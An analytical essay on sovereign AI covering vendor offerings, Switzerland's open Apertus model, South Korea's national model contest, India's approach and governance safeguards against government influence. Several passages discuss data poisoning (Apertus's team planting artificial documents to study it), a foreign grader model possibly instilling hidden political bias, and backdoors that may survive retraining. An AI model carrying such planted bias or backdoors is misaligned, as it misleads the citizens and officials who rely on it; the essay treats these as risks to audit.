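In *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (July 2026), Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues surveyed what companies sell as sovereign AI. They covered the flagship programmes of Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and OpenAI, plus a selection of smaller firms. They relied on public announcements and don't claim that the survey is complete.

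Nvidia sells "AI factories", ready-made data centres for AI that are often run by a national telephone company. Researchers found them in 25 countries. Nvidia reportedly earns about $30 billion, or 14% of its revenue, from sovereign AI. These data centres give local developers who used to be "at the back of the line" access to chips, and they let data stay in the country. But software written for Nvidia's chips is costly to rewrite for a competitor's, which makes it harder for buyers to switch away from Nvidia.

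The three cloud companies offer three levels of separation from the American provider. In the first, the American company still owns and runs everything, and the customer gets software controls. Microsoft, for example, lets customers hold their own encryption keys and revoke its access to their data. Microsoft and AWS have also promised to fight in court any order to suspend their services in Europe, which amounts to admitting that American law still applies to them. In the second, a local company operates the cloud using the American company's technology. S3NS in France, which the defence group Thales controls, uses Google's technology. In the third, the system is cut off from the provider's global network and sometimes from the internet altogether.

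These arrangements change who could tamper with a model in use. An employee in Seattle can't easily add a line to the system prompt on a disconnected server in Kuala Lumpur. That helps with claim A, that the model in use is the one the examiners checked. None of the three arrangements shows what the developer trained into the model.

OpenAI sells countries access to its models, not ownership of them. The researchers found 18 national partnerships under its "OpenAI for Countries" programme, about half of them tied to building data centres. Partner countries can have the models adapted to their languages and needs, but they can't inspect or modify the underlying system. OpenAI also coordinates the programme with the US government, so a localised model doesn't resolve the concerns of a country trying to rule out American influence.

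Smaller firms mostly build on foreign technology too. Sovereign Australia AI uses Nvidia's chips, and developers of local-language models commonly adapt an American model with open weights. Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that the products often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate" dependence. Stanford HAI has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and AWS, and one of the four researchers consults for Google. The finding is unflattering to these companies, which makes it more believable, but the advice that follows from it suits them better.

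### Is managed dependence enough?

The advice to governments is to manage their dependence on foreign technology instead of trying to end it, by building what is critical at home, buying abroad where that is efficient, and using open models to avoid being tied to one supplier. CSET describes Singapore as doing roughly this. It uses American and Chinese technology, has no advanced AI chips of its own, and concentrates on governance, data and applications, including a family of open models for South-East Asian languages.

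Using several suppliers seems right for most countries, if only because building a national model is out of reach. Ibrahim (2025), in *Switzerland's uphill climb to AI sovereignty*, reports that many people think even Switzerland is still far from AI sovereignty after investing millions. Using several suppliers also lets a ministry compare rival models, which it couldn't do with only a national model.

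The argument for managed dependence is weaker when a country can switch suppliers in theory but not in practice. When the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, customers abroad had no say. OpenAI has also shelved its data centre project in Britain, which was part of the country's plans for sovereign AI. To keep control of its dependence on a supplier, a country therefore needs at least a second model that it already runs on its own machines, and staff who have tested it.

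### How Switzerland built Apertus

Switzerland has gone further than almost anyone in making a national model that outsiders can check. Two public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025. It comes in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) are unusually frank in *Apertus* about how they made the model.

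The data came from existing public collections of web text. The team trained on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, and about 40% of the text was not in English. They removed pages whose owners had asked AI companies not to collect them, applying requests in place as of January 2025 to text gathered as far back as 2013. This removed about 8% of the English data and 4% of the rest. They also removed the most toxic 5% of documents in each of nine languages.

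Training the larger model took about 6 million chip-hours, on as many as 4,096 Nvidia chips at once. The researchers estimate that repeating the run would take 90 days and 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity, which they get from hydropower. They don't say what the run cost. The federal universities' governing body has put more than 20 million francs into the wider Swiss AI Initiative, in addition to the computing time. The report lists about a hundred contributors.

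The public can download the weights, intermediate checkpoints, training code, evaluation programs and post-training data, along with scripts that rebuild the pre-training data. The report also discloses problems during training. At one stage the team switched to a faster, less precise number format, saw the model's errors jump after about 300 billion tokens, and went back to an earlier checkpoint. Anyone re-running the training to test claim B would need to know this, because otherwise the training record would not seem to match the weights.

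To study data poisoning, the team planted a small number of artificial documents in its own model's pre-training data and published them. Auditors can practise on this large model and then check their findings against the published documents, an opportunity no closed developer offers.

The cost of all this shows in the scores. The table gives percentages of correct answers for the assistant versions of five models:

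| Model | Who made it | General knowledge (MMLU) | Competition mathematics | Questions about Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | Swiss universities | 69.6 | 30.8 | 67.2 |
| OLMo 2 32B | Ai2, US | 77.9 | 44.3 | 62.2 |
| EuroLLM 22B (preview) | European consortium | 65.3 | 38.0 | 61.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta, US | 87.5 | 60.3 | 74.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Alibaba, China | 86.6 | 67.8 | 70.0 |

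The first three models are fully open, and the last two have only open weights. Apertus leads the fully open models in this table on questions about Switzerland, but the American and Chinese open-weight models score higher. So building a model in a country doesn't by itself make it better at answering questions about that country. Apertus had other local strengths, such as nearly 47,000 training examples in Romansh, a national language with some 60,000 speakers.

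Part of the gap comes from the team's scruples about data licences. In a trial on the smaller model, keeping only post-training data with permissive licences lowered the average score by 5.8%. The mathematics scores were also lower because the team had not yet used a kind of reinforcement learning that most rivals had used.

*One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that the model had more than four million downloads and some real uses a year after its launch, but that weaknesses on key tasks still limited its competitiveness. Swiss AI Initiative's *APERTVS.ai* describes one of these uses, a version fine-tuned for in-house translation in Ticino, the Italian-speaking canton. Apertus 1.5, announced on Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus* page in October 2026, adds reasoning, a longer context and non-text input.

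### A Chinese judge of Swiss values

Apertus is "sovereign" in the sense that Swiss institutions made the decisions. Its post-training nevertheless passed through several foreign models.

For questions on which people's political or moral views differ, the team wrote a Swiss AI Charter, eleven articles that draw on values such as neutrality, consensus and federalism. The training then worked in four steps:

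1. Qwen3-32B, a model from Alibaba, sorted the questions into controversial and uncontroversial ones. It agreed with human labels 73% of the time. (Pairs of humans agreed with each other only 66% of the time, so the task is hard.)
2. Five models from Meta and Alibaba wrote answers, as did an early version of Apertus.
3. Qwen3-32B read the charter and scored each answer to a controversial question from 1 to 9 for how well it followed the charter. It also ranked the best ones against each other.
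4. The team trained Apertus to prefer the answers with higher scores.

The sorting, along with some added collections, produced about 73,000 controversial questions. Qwen, a Chinese model, helped decide which political questions needed special treatment, and then which answers best expressed Swiss constitutional values. If Qwen gave slightly higher marks to softer answers about Taiwan, Apertus would have learned to give softer answers. Ordinary bias in the grader would be enough to cause this, without any transfer of traits through meaningless data.

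Nobody has shown that this happened, but the team's test of the scoring would have missed it. The researchers had Qwen3-32B make a good answer worse step by step, then checked whether the model's scores fell accordingly. This shows that Qwen can recognise answers it has made worse, but not whether its scoring of answers about Taiwan matches a Swiss citizen's judgement.

If the model were closed, outsiders wouldn't know that Qwen had been the judge, so they couldn't investigate further. Because this model is open, anyone can give the same kinds of answers to a judge from another country and check whether the scores differ on Chinese subjects. Somebody should run this test, which would take far less computing power than training a model.

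The charter has a weak public mandate. The team surveyed 163 Swiss residents, and on average 97.3% of those with an opinion agreed with each article. But few people anywhere would oppose principles like "treating people with courtesy", and people who agree with a principle may still disagree with how a model applies it. The team plans to open the charter to wider participation.

### South Korea and the meaning of "from scratch"

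South Korea has chosen to develop its own AI through competition between companies. In 2025 the Ministry of Science and ICT picked five teams to build models that could rival those of the US and China, and it eliminates some at each stage. Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI model project*, reports that three were left in August 2026. The ministry is giving them about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips in the second half of the year, up from around 768. It is due to choose the final two early in 2027, according to Park (2026) in the Korean newspaper ETNews.

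These models are much larger than Apertus. Ahn and Seo (2026) report for the news site iNews24 that SK Telecom's A.X K2 has 688 billion parameters. The models have also performed well. The ministry said that Motif 3, from the start-up Motif Technologies, scored 47 on a widely used index of AI performance, the tenth best in the world and the highest outside the US and China. But the ministry gave more weight to usability and wider benefits, so it dropped Motif.

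The project was meant to produce models that Korean teams had built themselves, and in January 2026 a dispute broke out over whether they had. The head of Sionic AI, another Korean company, alleged that Upstage's Solar Open model was derived from a Chinese model, GLM-4.5-Air. The evidence was that certain numbers that control the scale of signals between layers were almost identical in the two models, as measured by cosine similarity.

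Cosine similarity can mislead here because training usually starts all these numbers at 1 and they tend to stay positive, so any two lists of them look alike. For example, (1.1, 0.9, 1.0) and (0.8, 1.2, 1.1) have a cosine similarity of 0.97, where 1 would mean the lists were exactly proportional. But the first list is high where the second is low, and their correlation is −0.96. Other researchers made a similar point about the real models.

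Upstage responded by showing its training logs and intermediate checkpoints at a public session, and the accuser then apologised. This public test of claim B took place within days, and it succeeded because Upstage had published its weights and kept its records. The session was weaker evidence than re-running the training, but a company that had copied the model would have had to fake a whole history of checkpoints at short notice.

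The part of Naver Cloud's model that processes images used weights from Alibaba's Qwen. Naver acknowledged this and defended it as a technical choice, but the ministry ruled that the model failed its standard of independence. Naver and NC AI were both eliminated in January.

After the first round, critics called for a stricter check of independence and more attention to usefulness. Seo (2026), also for iNews24, reports that the ministry raised the points for independence and usefulness from 10 to 15 in the second round. Ten outside experts also checked that each model met a minimum standard of independence. The ministry published the top score and the average in each category, but outsiders can't use these figures to repeat the experts' check.

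Both disputes concerned copied weights. But a team that trains every weight itself can still train on text that a Chinese or American model wrote, or use such a model to grade the answers, as the Swiss did, and comparing weights wouldn't reveal this. The published scoring categories don't include a test for favouritism either. They cover areas such as mathematics, Korean, safety and reliability, along with the opinions of 49 start-up executives and 185 members of the public.

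The competition also gives the ministry a lot of leverage over the teams, because the ministry supplies the chips, chooses the winners and, as of August, had yet to fix the scoring for the final round. A team would know this when deciding how its model should describe the government's record.

### India's mixed approach

*Sovereign AI* puts India's spending on the IndiaAI Mission at about $1.14 billion, which pays for national computing facilities and for open, multilingual tools from private firms. The IT ministry chose the start-up Sarvam AI to build the country's first home-grown foundation model.

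Sarvam built its early model, Sarvam-M, by further training a model from the French company Mistral. In February 2026 it presented models of 30 billion and 105 billion parameters that it had trained itself. If the Korean ministry's ranking is right, neither could have matched Motif 3 on the index South Korea uses. Sarvam has published weights, so outsiders can query and examine the models, but they can't reconstruct the training.

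CSET notes that India still relies on American chips and on cloud services from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. But Indian staff now choose the data and do the post-training, the steps that most affect a model's answers. Sarvam promises to process people's voices on Indian servers under Indian law. This protects users from foreign governments, though they still have to trust the Indian government.

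### Shared laboratories and public utilities

Countries that can't afford to build a strong model alone could build one together. The Centre for Future Generations has proposed a European-led "CERN for AI", named after the physics laboratory near Geneva that more than twenty states pay for jointly. It estimated the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years, several times what CERN spends.

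Shared control by several countries could help prevent hidden influence. At CERN, each member state has one vote on the governing council. If an AI laboratory worked the same way, a minister who wanted the model to give softer answers would have to persuade delegates from other countries, any of whom could object in public. Insiders from every member state would also see the training data.

The comparison with CERN has limits, though. CERN's discoveries, such as the Higgs boson, are not commercial products, and it can publish nearly everything it finds. Members of an AI laboratory would want its models for their companies and armies, and would soon have reasons to keep the best ones secret. They might also disagree over where to put the data centres and which languages to prioritise, while private companies released a new model every few months. If the laboratory spent €30 billion and fell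 a year behind, it would have trouble raising that much again.

In 2023, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium. It would be the only body allowed to develop the most advanced AI, and its members would ban such work everywhere else. A single secure laboratory might help prevent catastrophe, which was their aim, but it looks dangerous where hidden influence is concerned. Whoever captured the laboratory would control the only advanced model, and there would be no rival model to compare it with.

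A more modest idea is a public utility that would serve models to the public without necessarily training them. The Public AI Inference Utility, a non-profit, already offers Apertus and other public models through a website, partly on donated computing power. Such a utility has no advertisers or shareholders and costs a small fraction of what a laboratory does. Users still have to trust the operator not to add anything, so a utility ought to publish its prompts and use attestation. It can also only be as good as the models others give it, and donations are a fragile basis for a service that ministries depend on.

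### One country, three choices

A mid-sized country that wants an AI assistant for 100,000 civil servants can subscribe to a foreign service, adapt a foreign open-weight model, or train its own. The prices in this example are invented but plausible. Renting a chip costs $2.50 an hour, or about $21,900 a year, and a specialist costs $150,000 a year.

**The foreign service.** At $20 per person per month, the subscription costs $24 million a year.

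**The adapted model.** The country takes an open model with a trillion parameters. Each copy needs 16 chips, and 20 copies can handle the busiest hour, so the country needs 320 chips, which cost $7 million. Forty specialists cost $6 million, and retraining and testing cost another $2 million, for a total of $15 million.

**Its own model.** The country repeats the Apertus run, with 4,096 chips for 90 days:

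4,096 × 24 × 90 × $2.50 ≈ $22 million

It spends the same amount again on experiments, failed runs and post-training. A hundred specialists cost $15 million. Serving the model costs only about $1 million because it is small. The total for the first year is roughly $60 million.

| | Foreign service | Adapted open-weight model | Own model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year cost | $24 million | $15 million | $60 million |
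| Capability | The best on sale | About three months behind | Well behind, unless it spends far more |
| What outsiders can check | Answers only | Weights and the country's own changes | Everything, if the country publishes it |
| Routes left for foreign influence | All of them, including sudden changes and withdrawal | Whatever the first developer put in the weights | Web text, models used as teachers or judges, software and chips |
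| Routes left for domestic influence | Pressure on the provider, or instructions that officials add | Post-training and serving | Every stage |

Which option costs least depends on use. If only a tenth of the civil servants wanted the assistant, the subscription would cost $2.4 million and easily be the cheapest. A country that wanted its own model to compete with the leading ones would need much more computing power, and using ten times as much would add about $200 million to the cost of the main training run alone.

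The adapted model seems to offer the best value for most of the work. Its weakness is that retraining may not remove a bias or a backdoor in the original weights. The country can reduce this risk by running a second open model from a rival country and asking both the same questions whenever money or foreign policy is at stake.

Training a small model still has some value as practice. People who have done it know where to look for hidden bias, and a country needs them to examine models built by others. But it could get much of that experience by joining the Swiss effort, which already publishes everything, instead of starting from scratch.

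### When the principal is at home

The main objection to sovereign AI is that it may only replace foreign influence with domestic influence. Stanford HAI notes that authoritarian governments have used the language of internet and digital sovereignty to justify censorship and surveillance. China has its own AI industry at nearly every layer, and its models refuse questions about Tiananmen because the Chinese government requires it.

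A domestic principal can also be more dangerous than a foreign one. A foreign government that biases a chatbot can't tax the people who use it, arrest them or run their elections, but their own government can. A national model could also be used in schools, courts and benefit offices, where people have no choice about using it. If its output wrongly states that a citizen has no right to appeal, for example, the citizen may well believe it.

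Sovereign development doesn't have to end this way, but the protection has to come from rules about the government and not from the model's nationality. Several would help:

- **Distance from ministers.** Parliament could fund the developer for several years at a time, and give the appointment of its board to more than one party. A team that must please a ministry to get next year's chips, as in South Korea, lacks this protection. Apertus's universities have more of it.
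- **Published values.** The developer should publish the rules that the model follows, as the Swiss did with their charter, and announce every change in advance with time for objections.
- **Everything open, for every version in use.** This includes the system prompt and any changes that a ministry makes for its own offices. The open release of a base model says little about the chatbot in the tax office.
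- **Examiners whom the government doesn't choose.** Opposition parties, universities and foreign institutes should be able to test the model and publish what they find. They have the motive that the government's own agencies lack.
- **A way out.** No law should make the national model the only one that schools or public offices may use. People can then compare its answers with those of a foreign model, and an official can stop relying on it.

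Logging ministers' requests and protecting employees who report them would matter as much in sovereign AI development as in the US. Together, these measures would make influence hard to hide in a country with working courts and a free press.

These rules would be much less effective in a country without checks on government power, because a government that controls parliament can repeal them. It would be harder for that government to remove the evidence, because once people abroad have downloaded a model's weights, data and checkpoints, no later government can recall them. Anyone could then ask the old model and the new one the same questions. If Switzerland ever had such a government, people could use the many existing copies of Apertus to compare it with its replacement.
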